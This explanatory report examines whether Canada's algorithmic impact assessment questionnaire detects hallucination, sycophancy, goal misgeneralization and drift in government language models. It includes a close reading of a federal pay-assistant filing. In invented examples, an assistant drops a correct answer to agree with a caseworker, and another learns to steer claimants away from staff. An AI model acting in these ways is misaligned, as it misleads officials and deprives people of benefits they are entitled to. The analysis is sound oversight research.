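# Do government algorithmic impact assessments catch the failures of language models?

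## What impact assessments are and which failures they would have to catch

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured questionnaire that an organisation completes about an automated system's likely effects on people, usually before using the system. A government department might complete one before software ranks its visa applications, flags suspicious benefit claims or summarises files for its caseworkers. In the best-known example, Canadian federal departments answer a fixed set of questions, and the resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

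Governments began using these questionnaires when most of their automated systems applied written rules or calculated scores. Departments now also use language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers, summaries and letters. A language model can state a falsehood fluently (hallucination), give way to a user who is wrong (sycophancy), pursue a goal that its developers never intended (goal misgeneralization), or start behaving differently months after a department approved it (drift). An assessment that misses these failures can put a system in the wrong tier, or in the right tier with safeguards that don't test for them.

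### Origins

Impact assessments come from environmental policy. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires a federal agency to study how a proposed project would affect the human environment and report the findings in an environmental impact statement. Privacy law borrowed the idea, and since the E-Government Act of 2002, US federal agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments, which list the personal information a system handles and how the agency protects it. European data protection law requires a similar assessment for any handling of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of five such regimes by a New York research institute, describes a common core process in which someone documents an undertaking, evaluates its possible effects, and assigns responsibility for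 the result.

Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, argues in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, when its builders know enough to estimate those effects but have too little incentive to try, and when the public has no other way of finding out about them.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) covered software that public agencies used to score defendants for risk, predict crime, rate teachers or match pupils to schools. Few agencies had to disclose that they used it. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the system less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to assess their own systems for inaccuracy, bias and harm. The other four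 elements of their proposal were public notice, a comment period, a way for people to challenge a bad assessment or a harmful use, and access for outside researchers to examine the systems once they were running.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making took effect in April 2019 and made an assessment compulsory for federal departments. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), users of the assessment have included the employment and transport agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The officials who maintain the assessment questionnaire call it a work in progress and have revised its criteria and scoring.

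### Questionnaire, narrative, register

The term "algorithmic impact assessment" covers very different documents. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls it an umbrella term for a range of processes. Three forms matter most for government use.

Canada's AIA is a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a version with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department can complete it quickly, and two departments' results are at least nominally comparable. In a narrative assessment, officials answer open questions in prose about what the system does, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Environmental impact statements work this way and can run to hundreds of pages, a length that critics of the US National Environmental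 Policy Act complain about. The European data protection assessment is also largely descriptive, though the law does not require publication. A register entry, the lightest of the three forms, is a public notice that a system exists and what it is for. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep registers of the algorithms in their public services.

Selbst strongly prefers open questions. The version of Canada's form that Selbst examined had a menu for who collected the training data: the department, another federal body, another level of government, or a foreign government or third party. The selected option doesn't show why the department used that data or what effects it expected. A fixed question can cover only problems its author already knew about, whereas a written account of design choices can help investigators trace a new problem that appears later. This limit matters for language models because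 the first Canadian form dates from 2019, before departments had any to assess.

### What changes with a language model

The early proposals addressed systems like the tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help screeners decide which reports of child abuse need an in-person investigation. It uses public records about a family to predict whether someone will refer the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. People have objected to much about this tool, but it is easy to describe on a form because it has one purpose, a known population and a narrow output. An analyst can also compare its predictions with what later happened and calculate an error rate.

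Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might write, and its mistakes differ in kind. For example, it might include an invented deadline in one answer and leave out an important exception in the next. The department usually rents access to the model from a supplier instead of building its own, so it may be unable to say what the training data contained, and the supplier may replace the model on its own schedule.

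The same tool also serves many purposes. Canada's rules apply to systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, published in its current form in June 2025, the rules therefore cover a summary of client information that helps an officer determine eligibility, but not an AI summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues. An officer could produce both with the same language model on the same day. The scored questionnaire assumes that a project team can describe "the system" and "the decision", but the staff who use a general-purpose assistant partly determine both from day to day.

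### The four failures

The government examples in this part are invented.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a caseworker might ask an AI benefits assistant whether a widow who has lived abroad can claim, and the assistant might cite a nonexistent paragraph of the regulations that waives the residence rule. The definition includes unsupported statements because an official who has to give reasons for a decision can't use a statement that nothing in the file supports, even if it happens to be true.

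Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose the same assistant correctly answers that an applicant earns too much to qualify. The caseworker replies, "I'm fairly sure he's eligible." The assistant apologises and changes its answer, even though the caseworker has given no new information about the applicant's income.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model performs well in training but pursues a different, wrongly learned goal in new situations. For example, a department might train an enquiry assistant and reward it only when it solves a claimant's problem. If the problems solved in training all happened to be ones that never went to a human official, the assistant would earn the same rewards whether its goal was to solve problems or to keep claimants away from staff, and it might learn the second goal. If a new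 law then created claims that only staff may decide, the assistant would skilfully talk people out of telephoning. This differs from incompetence because the assistant is still good at what it does, and from a badly chosen reward because the department rewarded the right thing.

Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour caused by a new model version, new inputs or changed surroundings. Suppose a department tests a tool that summarises letters from the public and approves it in March. In June the supplier installs a newer model, and the summaries begin to omit appeal deadlines. Drift can also happen without a new version, for instance when claimants start sending photographs of documents instead of typed text.

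An inspector needs a different comparison to detect each of the four failures. Hallucination can be found by checking one answer against the regulations. To find sycophancy, the inspector needs at least two conversations in which the user asks the same question but expresses a different opinion. To find drift, the inspector has to ask the same questions on different dates, so a single test before launch cannot detect it, however thorough. To find goal misgeneralization, the inspector has to test the model in situations unlike those in training and then infer a goal from its behaviour, which leaves more room for argument than checking a citation does.

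The categories can overlap in a single incident. If a caseworker insists that an exemption exists and the assistant invents a paragraph number for it, the answer is both sycophantic and hallucinated. Drift is a change in behaviour over time, and that change may well be an increase in one of the other failures.

### Asked, scored, checked

A questionnaire would catch a failure only if it includes a question about the failure, the answer is scored (meaning it can change the tier), and the tier requires a check that would measure the failure.

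In another invented example, this one without computers, the owner of a paper mill applies for a permit and must state on the form whether the plant will discharge waste water into a river. A "yes" moves the mill from a light permit to a strict one, which requires the owner to sample the river every month, above and below the outlet, and report the difference. The form passes on all three counts. If the strict permit instead required a higher fence and annual staff training, the form would still include the question and the answer would still put the mill in the right risk class, but nobody would know what was in the water.

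A check has to fit the failure it is meant to catch. For a language model, that check will usually be a model evaluation, in which someone gives the model, or the system built on it, a set of tasks and measures the results. A safeguard such as human review can reduce the harm from a failure without measuring how often it happens. Such a safeguard is useful, but it does not meet the third condition.

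### The case for leaving model defects out

Someone who runs one of these programmes could object that the three-part test is the wrong standard for an impact assessment, because the assessment is about what happens to people, and engineers should deal with defects in models.

A form full of questions about model defects might crowd out the questions found only in an impact assessment. Data & Society describes a "specification dilemma", in which an algorithmic system can cause as much harm when it works exactly as its designers specified as when it makes errors. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest if it picks out the wrong man, but even if it identifies everyone correctly, it can frighten people away from a demonstration, a harm that accuracy figures don't measure. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) add in *Obligations to assess* that engineers are already well practised at measuring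 error rates and efficiency. They see the duty to follow a system's consequences several steps beyond its technical parameters as the new element in assessment laws.

The second part of the reply is that the form exists to trigger other safeguards. Under an earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a level I system needed no peer review, while a level IV system needed a review by at least two qualified experts (or publication of its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal), a human to make the final decision, and approval from the Treasury Board. The directive requires testing and monitoring of outcomes at every level, so a department could discover that its assistant hallucinates even if the word "hallucination" appears nowhere on the form.

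This defence is right that a triage form need not make the diagnosis. But it assumes that officials can judge the stakes without knowing how the system tends to fail, which is doubtful for language models. Suppose an assistant that talks directly to claimants gives way under pressure. Claimants who argue will then get different answers from claimants who don't. The forms exist to catch effects on people such as this unequal treatment, but an official who has never heard of sycophancy has no reason to predict it. The safeguards also assume that human decision-makers will notice when a summary is false, since they can't otherwise protect claimants from it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them less likely to notice.

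### How assessments construct their impacts

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection to impact assessments of every kind, which is that they measure impacts as stand-ins for the harms people suffer. An environmental assessment estimates how much a project will raise the level of pollutants in a river, but doesn't measure the illnesses, the spoiled crops or the lost pleasure of a clean river. In Data & Society's hiring example, the impact might be a difference between an algorithm's error rates for men and women, and the harm is that someone unfairly fails to get a job.

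Institutions need such stand-ins to act, but a stand-in can become too loosely connected to the harm it represents. Metcalf and colleagues point to the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned of its role in Myanmar, from which 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants followed the accepted guidelines and found an "actual impact" on rights such as security and privacy, but they did not mention the refugee crisis.

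An assessment also cannot show that it is complete. The form is supposed to cover the harms the system could cause, but the department identifies those harms by completing the form. Metcalf and colleagues call this circularity the assessor's regress. They argue that it can be stopped only by a forum with legitimate authority, meaning a body that can question the account and order changes. A department that assesses its own system and approves its own answers has no such forum. They also discuss Canadian critics' complaint that a scored yes/no form provides shallow accountability, because it did not require departments to explain how a system worked or which metrics they had used. Watkins and colleagues add that assessing an impact does not necessarily mean addressing the harm behind it.

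Adding questions about the four failures would not necessarily close the gap, because a hallucination rate is also only a stand-in for harm. If an assistant gets 3 per cent of its answers wrong, we can't tell from that figure whether the errors fell on idle queries or on people who then missed an appeal deadline. Metcalf and colleagues warn specifically against assessments limited to what technical tools can measure. The existing forms are still open to criticism, because a failure that no question covers is never treated as an impact, and nobody has to answer for it.

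Selbst's *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes two goals for impact assessments: to make builders think about social effects early, and to leave a record that others can learn from. Selbst, who was writing mainly about private firms, expected fear of liability and the profit motive to frustrate the first goal, at least in the short term, but the second can succeed even when compliance is patchy. How much a scored questionnaire adds to the record depends heavily on the boxes where officials write in their own words. Canada's form has some of these boxes, and departments publish the answers with the rest of the form, although they earn no points.

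## What Canada's questionnaire asks and how it scores a language model

Only answers chosen from a fixed list earn points on Canada's form, and few of the points depend on the kind of model a department uses. The 65 risk questions fall into six areas, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool page, updated on 28 May 2026.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
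|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 100% |

A system's impact level depends on its score as a percentage of the 169 possible points. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. Each level spans about 42 points, and the worst possible answers to all nine algorithm questions would add a little over a third of that. The data and impact questions together carry 107 points, nearly two thirds of the total, and many of them are about how sensitive the information is and how badly a decision could hurt someone.

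This weighting makes sense because a crude formula that can cut off a disability benefit deserves closer attention than a neural network that sorts parking permit applications. A form that gave most of its points to the algorithm might rank the neural network higher. But the weighting does little to distinguish a system that does a job reliably from one that does the same job badly.

### The discount for safeguards

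Another 41 questions cover safeguards and carry 77 points, 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails, appeals and privacy protections. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, which takes 62, the tool deducts 15% from its raw impact score. Any lower total, even 61, leaves the raw score unchanged.

A system with a raw score of 90 has 53% of the maximum 169 points, which puts it at Level III. With enough "yes" answers about safeguards, a 15% deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The deduction moves any raw score from about 86 to 99 down from Level III to Level II, and it can keep a system with a raw score of 149 below Level IV. In a real filing from Public Services and Procurement Canada, it lowered a raw score of 54 to 46.

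The deduction is a percentage, so it is largest for the riskiest systems. It takes 15 points off a raw score of 100, as many as the entire algorithm area can add.

Departments complete the form twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. Many of the safeguard questions change from the future tense to the present or past tense the second time. Departments publish the second set of answers, so the final discount depends on safeguards they say are already in place. A "yes" earns the same points however well the safeguard works.

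### How the form describes a model

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (spring 2025) gives the wording of the questions. The revised tool followed in June and, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The tool now has 106 questions, compared with around 80 listed on the start page of an earlier version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The spring 2025 text doesn't give the points for each answer, but its algorithm section has nine questions with fixed answers, which matches the scoring table, and the May 2026 tool page still describes questions on the same subjects.

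A team will find it hard to describe a language model on this form. It can tick "content generation" as a capability, but the form defines that as analysing large data sets to categorise, personalise and "serve specific content for specific contexts". This definition fits a website that chooses which notice to show a visitor at least as well as it fits a program that writes the notice.

The team must also classify the model as deterministic or probabilistic. The form defines a probabilistic model as one that infers "several models to explain data". A language model usually picks each word from a range of likely ones, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. This matters to claimants, but the definition doesn't cover it.

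The form also offers a choice between "discriminative" and "generative". Its examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, two statistical methods for sorting things into classes. A naïve Bayes spam filter, for instance, learns how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, then uses those frequencies to classify new messages. Statisticians call this a generative model, in an older sense of the word, because it describes how each kind of message is made up. A sensible team would still tick "generative" for a chatbot, but a team with a mail sorter could tick it too, so the answer doesn't show whether the system writes sentences that a claimant might believe.

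Readers of the filing may still learn that the system is a language model, because the form has an unscored box where the team describes the model and explains why they chose it.

Some of the scored questions apply indirectly to language models. A department using one should answer "yes" when the form asks whether the algorithm is difficult to interpret or explain. It should also report that the system analyses unstructured data such as text files, and often that the system makes assessments requiring judgement. A language model will therefore probably score higher than a set of written rules doing the same work, which is reasonable. But it gets the extra points for being opaque and reading free text, and it gets the same number whether or not anyone has tested it carefully.

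### Hallucination

The form has several questions about accuracy, most of them about the information going into the system. A department must state whether it has measures to ensure that personal information is accurate, and whether it has a process to manage the risk of outdated or unreliable data. These questions suit a program that applies a formula, since correct inputs and a correct formula give a correct result, but a language model can invent a date even when the file it reads is accurate.

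The questionnaire also lists accuracy among the concerns that people might have raised when the department consulted them. The department ticks the box only if someone raised accuracy, and then describes what it did about the concern. Consultation belongs to the safeguards half of the form, so ticking the box can't raise the raw score.

The impact area comes closer, with a question about how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, on a scale from little impact to very high impact. This is useful because an invented residence rule could make an eligible widow look ineligible, and the department has to consider what would happen to her. But the department is estimating the damage from one mistake, and the form has no question about how often the system makes mistakes.

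Suppose two departments use assistants to summarise benefit files. One assistant states something false in one summary out of a hundred, and the other in one out of five. Both teams could truthfully give identical answers to all 65 risk questions and receive the same impact level.

One question on the form is whether the department has compared the system's performance for people of different ages, languages, races and so on. A department that did this properly would have to measure errors, and might find, for example, more false statements in summaries of letters written in imperfect English. But the question is about differences between groups, so the department would have no difference to report if the system hallucinated equally for everyone.

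Language models can easily get credit on one safeguard question, which is whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required. A language model can always produce reasons, but they may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer, and they may cite a regulation that doesn't exist. A "yes" therefore may not mean that an official can trace the result, as it would for a rule-based system.

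### Sycophancy and wrongly learned goals

No question on the form covers whether a system changes its answers to suit the person using it. The closest is a safeguard question about whether the system considers only information relevant to the decision. An officer's hunch that an applicant is eligible isn't relevant information, so a department whose assistant changes its answers to match such hunches should answer "no". But the form doesn't require departments to run the paired conversations that would reveal this behavior.

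The form also gives credit for training staff about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. This training is useful, but it doesn't address sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. An officer trained to challenge the assistant may ask it a leading question, get her own opinion back, and take it as confirmation.

Two of the other safeguards could make a system look safer than it is. One question on the form is about logging the cases in which someone overrode the system. If the assistant backs down as soon as an officer objects, the officer has nothing to override and the log stays empty. Another question is about collecting feedback from users, who may well give good ratings to an assistant that agrees with them.

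The form has no question about goal misgeneralization either. A department must describe, in an open text box, how it will keep the system focused on the client needs the department has identified, which at least gives someone a reason to think about what the system is for. Another question is whether the training and testing data represent the clients. This is relevant because a wrongly learned goal becomes apparent when conditions differ from those in training.

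Training data that represents the clients isn't enough, however. The invented enquiry assistant that learned to keep claimants away from staff could have been trained on data covering every age group and region in the right proportions and still have failed, because the trouble began with a new kind of claim. The department would also have had encouraging answers to the questions about performance targets, since an assistant that discourages people from telephoning will shorten the queue.

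### Drift

The form covers drift better than it covers the other failures. One risk question is whether the algorithm will "continue to learn and evolve" as people use it, and a department that answers "yes" must state whether it has a way to monitor the changes.

The question's wording suits a system that adjusts itself after each case. A language model rented from a supplier usually stays the same until the supplier replaces it with a new version, perhaps overnight. The department can therefore truthfully answer "no", and then the follow-up question about monitoring doesn't apply. Other questions cover who developed the system, who configured it and whether it is an off-the-shelf product, but none covers who decides when the model changes or whether the department will get advance notice.

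Monitoring returns among the safeguards. Five questions there bear on drift:

- whether there is an up-to-date log of changes to the model and the system
- whether the audit trail shows which version supported each decision
- whether it records modifications to the system's operation or performance
- whether the team will regularly retrain the model or review the rules
- whether the department has monitoring processes to detect changes in performance over time

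A team that could honestly answer "yes" to all of these questions would have a fair chance of noticing when a new model version began to omit appeal deadlines from its summaries. But a "no" to any of them adds nothing to the raw score, and a department can miss 15 of the 77 safeguard points and still qualify for the discount. The 37 questions outside the consultation area are worth slightly less than two points each on average, so at that rate a department would lose about nine points for five "no" answers. A system with no monitoring for drift could therefore still move down a level because of its other safeguards.

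Departments must also update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. Under the Government of Canada's guide on the scope of the directive, changes that call for a new assessment include upgrading a system's analytical capabilities or changing the population it affects. Routine maintenance doesn't call for one, nor does retraining that doesn't significantly affect the system's capabilities or functioning.

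It isn't obvious where a supplier's new model version belongs. To tell whether the effect is significant, the department would have to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results, which is itself the test for drift. So the rule works if the department is already testing for drift, and otherwise depends on the supplier's description of the update.

### When the department doesn't know

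Under the form's instructions, departments must answer every question so that the score can be accurate, and must select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer.

This rule is cautious about safeguards, since a department that can't tell whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. It is not cautious about risks, because a department that doesn't know the answer gets the same score as one that gives the safest answer.

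A few questions offer an "unsure" option with a box for explanation, including those about whether the data represent the clients and whether they contain biases. Most questions have no such option. If a supplier won't disclose whether it uses officers' conversations to update its model, the department can't know whether the system learns as people use it, and the lowest-scoring answer is presumably "no".

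The rule can lower a system's level. A system that would score 94 (56%, Level III) if the department knew every answer scores 84 (50%, Level II) if the department lacks answers worth 10 points. Departments that rent language models are especially likely to benefit, since they know less about their systems than departments that write the rules their systems follow.

### What each level requires

The table below shows the main safeguards for each level. It follows the draft in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which officials released for consultation before the directive's revision in June 2025. The peer review column matches the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which describes the current rule.

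| Level | Peer review | People's part in the decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system may decide without direct human involvement; staff take part in quality assurance and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | At least one expert | As at Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | At least one expert | A person reviews the output for accuracy and appropriateness and makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
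| IV | At least two experts | As at Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the draft also requires a plain-language notice to clients and some staff training. Training must be recurring and more technical at Levels III and IV. From Level II up, a client who is refused a benefit must receive an explanation of how the system reached its output and how officers used that output. The explanation could help expose a hallucination, since the client may be the only person who knows that a statement about her is false.

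In the worked example with a raw score of 90, the safeguards discount moves the system from Level III to Level II, so the department no longer needs a person to review each output for accuracy or to make the final decision. Of all the requirements that vary by level, this review comes closest to a check for hallucination. Enough good answers about audit trails, consultation and privacy can therefore remove a department's obligation to check outputs.

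The table of requirements has no row for testing, and human review isn't a measurement, as the first section explained. Experts and ministers scrutinize a Level IV system more than a Level I system, but the directive doesn't require harder or longer testing of the model's behavior.

Peer review might fill that gap. The guide recommends that reviewers have access to the model where possible, and it suggests giving them documents such as performance figures and evidence of bias testing. It also warns that models can perform differently over time and for different groups. A determined reviewer could use all this to examine the model closely. But the reviewer's basic task is to validate the answers on the form and assess the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so an expert can complete a review that meets the guide's description without asking the assistant any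 questions.

The review also takes place before launch, so the expert can't examine later versions of the model. The report must record which version the expert reviewed.

Reviewers have to confirm that the impact level is right, and if they find discrepancies in the answers, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. This could correct some of the low scores that come from unknown answers, but it can't help when a system is wrongly placed at Level I, because systems at that level have no reviewer.

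### Systems outside the directive

All of this applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada says about 97 departments are covered. The Canada Revenue Agency and the Canadian Armed Forces aren't among them, and national security systems are exempt, though the government encourages departments to comply as far as they can. Experiments that have no effect on real clients are exempt too.

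The directive applies when officers use a chatbot to recommend a course of action, but not when a chatbot directs clients to government websites. It also doesn't apply to the use of AI for brainstorming, research or drafting documents where nobody's rights or interests are affected.

This distinction was easy to make when a chatbot was a menu with links. A language model is less predictable. A widow who asks it where to find the rules on living abroad may get the right link, followed by a confident but wrong account of them. If she then decides not to apply, there will be no administrative decision to review.

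General-purpose assistants raise a similar difficulty inside government. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* describes CANChat, a chatbot that the government's IT agency was piloting as an in-house alternative to commercial tools. Its uses included drafting and editing, which can fall outside the directive. If an officer also used it to summarise an applicant's file for an eligibility decision, the directive would apply, but the department would have bought and launched nothing new, so nothing would obviously prompt anyone to complete an assessment.

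Tools outside the directive still have to meet rules on security, privacy and information management, and the scope guide suggests that departments consider voluntarily following the directive. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) refers departments to a guide on using generative AI, which covers the technology's limitations and principles for responsible use but doesn't assign an impact level.

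### Whether the baseline duties do the catching

The remaining defence of the form is that the testing and monitoring the directive requires as a baseline will find what the questions miss. The 2023 directive required departments to develop processes to test data and models for unintended bias and other factors that might unfairly affect outcomes. The 2024 draft added testing for accuracy and a duty to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use them to correct problems. Officials say the revision adopted in 2025 enhanced testing and monitoring.

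This is a good answer for hallucination. A team that tests its assistant on questions with known answers will learn roughly how often it makes things up, and the word "accuracy" gives the team a reason to run that test even for a Level I system. But the questionnaire itself doesn't catch the problem, since the duty applies at every level and would apply even if nobody had calculated a score.

The directive's main weakness is that it doesn't define a passing result. The draft requires departments to develop testing processes and monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis", but it sets no minimum number of test questions, acceptable error rate or monitoring interval. A department could try twenty easy questions before launch and arguably have complied.

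Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that this had been a problem in practice. Departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but "Unfortunately, that wasn't developed," Casovan said, as recorded by openparliament.ca. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's web page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, from the time of the 2024 consultation, lists guidance on scope, peer review and completing the questionnaire, and a forthcoming guide to reporting, but no guide to testing models.

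Monitoring outcomes also may not reveal errors in what a model writes. In a benefits programme, the outcomes are grants and refusals. If an assistant leaves a doctor's letter out of its summary and the officer refuses the claim, the result looks like any other refusal. An increase in refusals might attract attention, but a small one could have many explanations. The complaints log would help if the claimant realised what had happened and complained.

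Monitoring could catch drift if the department kept a fixed set of test cases and ran them regularly. The directive gives the government a right to access and test suppliers' systems, including all released versions, when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case. That right would help someone reconstruct what went wrong, but it doesn't oblige the department to compare versions when the supplier updates the model.

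The baseline duties offer the least protection against sycophancy and goal misgeneralization. A sycophantic assistant could get full marks on an accuracy test of neutrally worded questions, because the questions contain no opinion for it to agree with. An assistant that learned the wrong goal could also pass if the test cases resemble its training. The directive's reference to "other factors" that could affect outcomes is broad enough to include both failures, but a team would have to know about them already to think to test for them.

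### The three-part test

The table below counts the baseline duties as checks, even though they don't depend on the level.

| Failure | Asked | Scored | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Indirectly, as a concern about accuracy that consultees may raise and as the harm from wrongly including or overlooking someone | The severity of such an error counts; its frequency doesn't | Partly: accuracy testing with no set standard, and human review of outputs at Levels III and IV |
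| Sycophancy | No; the nearest questions concern relevant information and automation bias | No | No specific check |
| Goal misgeneralization | No; the nearest questions concern client needs and representative data | Only through the answer about data | No specific check |
| Drift | Yes, though a department can answer "no" for a fixed model that its supplier replaces | Learning in use can raise the score; a lack of monitoring among the safeguards can't | Partly: scheduled monitoring of outcomes, with no required comparison between model versions |

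## What departments wrote in their published assessments

Canada's form has no question about how often a system states something false, but it has many boxes where a team could report that rate. The federal pay department's filing for an AI assistant is a good place to look for it, because the team filled in those boxes at length and published two versions.

Public Services and Procurement Canada runs Phoenix, a payroll system that has underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay federal employees since its launch in 2016. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), more than 233,000 overdue pay transactions were still unprocessed in September 2025, and 29% of employees had an error in their basic pay or acting pay (for temporarily filling a more senior job) in the 2024–25 fiscal year. The department built the assistant to help its compensation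 agents, who process pay changes, get through the old cases faster.

### The pay assistant

The later version of the filing, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, describes how the tool works. Software pulls the relevant facts from an employee's pay record. The assistant compares them with collective agreements, directives and internal job aids, then writes a summary with advice for the agent. For example, the summary might flag that the salary in the pay record differs from the one the collective agreement sets for the employee's grade. The agent decides what to do about the difference.

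The team doesn't state in the filing whether the assistant is a language model. They name no model or supplier, and they compare the algorithms to a recipe whose steps have to happen in order, which sounds like a rule-based program. But Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2024), a notice about the department's "Virtual Assistant" pilot, lists "generative" among its keywords and describes a tool that offers agents "natural language conversations with document references". The pilot had the same users and purpose, so the assistant very probably contains a language model alongside ordinary database queries, but a reader who had only the filing couldn't be sure.

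The team used version 0.10.0 of the form. Its answers gave a raw impact score of 54 and a mitigation score of 38. The mitigation score qualified for the safeguards discount, which reduced the final score to 46, or Level II.

### Errors in the filing

The filing contains no error rate and no accuracy test results. The team mentioned possible errors by the assistant only as something for agents to handle, writing in three answers that agents can "check for errors, and make amendments as required". For accuracy, the team relied on the approved documents that the assistant consults. Those documents make invented rules less likely, but a language model can still misread a genuine directive or attach the wrong salary to a grade.

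Having agents check the assistant's answers also conflicts with the reason for building it. Agents had told the team that they lost the most time looking things up, and the team wrote that the assistant "eliminates the need to look up information manually". But an agent who wants to check a salary figure has to look it up in the collective agreement. A citation would make this much quicker, and the team gives an example of the assistant citing its source. Yet in the questions about safeguards, the team answered "no" to whether the system's key decision points would be linked to the relevant legislation, policy or procedure.

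The filing's only performance figure is a 22% reduction in "touch time", the time an agent spends working on a case. This helps in judging whether the tool saves labour but not whether its advice is correct, since an agent who accepted every suggestion without reading the sources would save even more time.

The filing is better on drift. The team promised a log of changes to the model, an audit trail that identifies the version behind each recommendation, and records of modifications to the system's performance. An investigator could use those records to find which version gave a piece of bad advice. But the filing gives no version number for the assistant, only one for the questionnaire (0.10.0). That version of the questionnaire lacked the current form's question about monitoring performance over time, and the team didn't volunteer a plan to compare successive versions of the assistant.

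### Where the 54 points came from

Questions about data account for 31 of the 54 points. The assistant scored points for using sensitive personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other systems. The two questions about the algorithm added no points, because the team answered that the algorithm wasn't a trade secret and wouldn't be difficult to interpret or explain.

That second answer may be right. The team explained that the assistant lists the steps it took to reach each recommendation. An agent can follow the list if it is a log of database queries and rules, but a list written by a language model may not match how the model arrived at its advice. The filing doesn't contain enough detail to tell which kind of list the assistant produces.

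The team rated the effect of decisions on people's health and well-being as "moderate impact" and explained that compensation agents would have less dull work and more job satisfaction. It rated the effect on economic interests as "little to no impact" and cited cost savings and faster resolution of cases. Neither explanation covers an employee who receives the wrong pay, although the team had answered elsewhere on the form that the clients were particularly vulnerable.

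The team may have assumed that agents would catch the assistant's mistakes. It also noted that agents can amend an incorrect transaction, which is a fair reason to call the effects brief and likely reversible. But the low impact score then depends on how well agents check the assistant's work, and the filing contains no figures on that.

Three other answers are hard to interpret:

- The team answered "no" to whether there would be a recourse process for clients who wish to challenge a decision. It may have meant only that employees would use existing channels, but this question has no box for an explanation.
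- It claimed a point for using information within a closed system, which the form defines as having "no connections to the Internet, Intranet or any other system". It also answered that the assistant would interface with other IT systems and would need data from an internet- or telephony-connected device.
- It answered that the department itself had collected the data used to train the system. If the assistant runs on a general-purpose language model, the model's developer collected nearly all of that data, and the answer fits only the department's own additions.

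Readers can spot the contradiction about the closed system because both answers are in the same document, but they would not notice a wrong answer that conflicted with nothing else in it.

### From synthetic data to real pay records

In the earlier version of the filing, Public Services and Procurement Canada described an assistant that worked only on synthetic data, meaning invented accounts made to resemble real ones. By the later version, the assistant was using data from Phoenix. A risk score should reflect this change, because a mistake about an invented employee harms nobody.

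The raw impact score was 54 in both versions. In the earlier version, the team had already answered that the assistant used personal information and that its data were highly sensitive, so the switch to real records added no points. The team had probably answered for the system it was planning to build. That would be cautious, but its explanations in the same filing relied on the data being synthetic. The team wrote that there would be no impact on privacy or dignity from using "AI and synthetic data". In the later version, it replaced "synthetic" with "production" and kept the same conclusion.

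Only one scored answer changed between the versions. The team said the assistant was not a closed system when it used synthetic data but became one when it was connected to Phoenix. This raised the mitigation score from 37 to 38, so the assistant scored as slightly safer once it began to use real people's records. The extra point didn't affect the final score.

The 22% reduction in touch time is also the same in both versions. Agents may have measured it in a trial before the first filing, but the team didn't explain how it obtained the figure or whether it repeated the measurement on live data.

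Some of the rewriting made the intended workflow clearer to outsiders. In the later version, the team gave more concrete examples of the assistant's advice and added that transactions would still go through the existing verification process. The team also stated which facts the assistant ignores, such as an employee's date of birth in an acting case.

### From old cases to new ones

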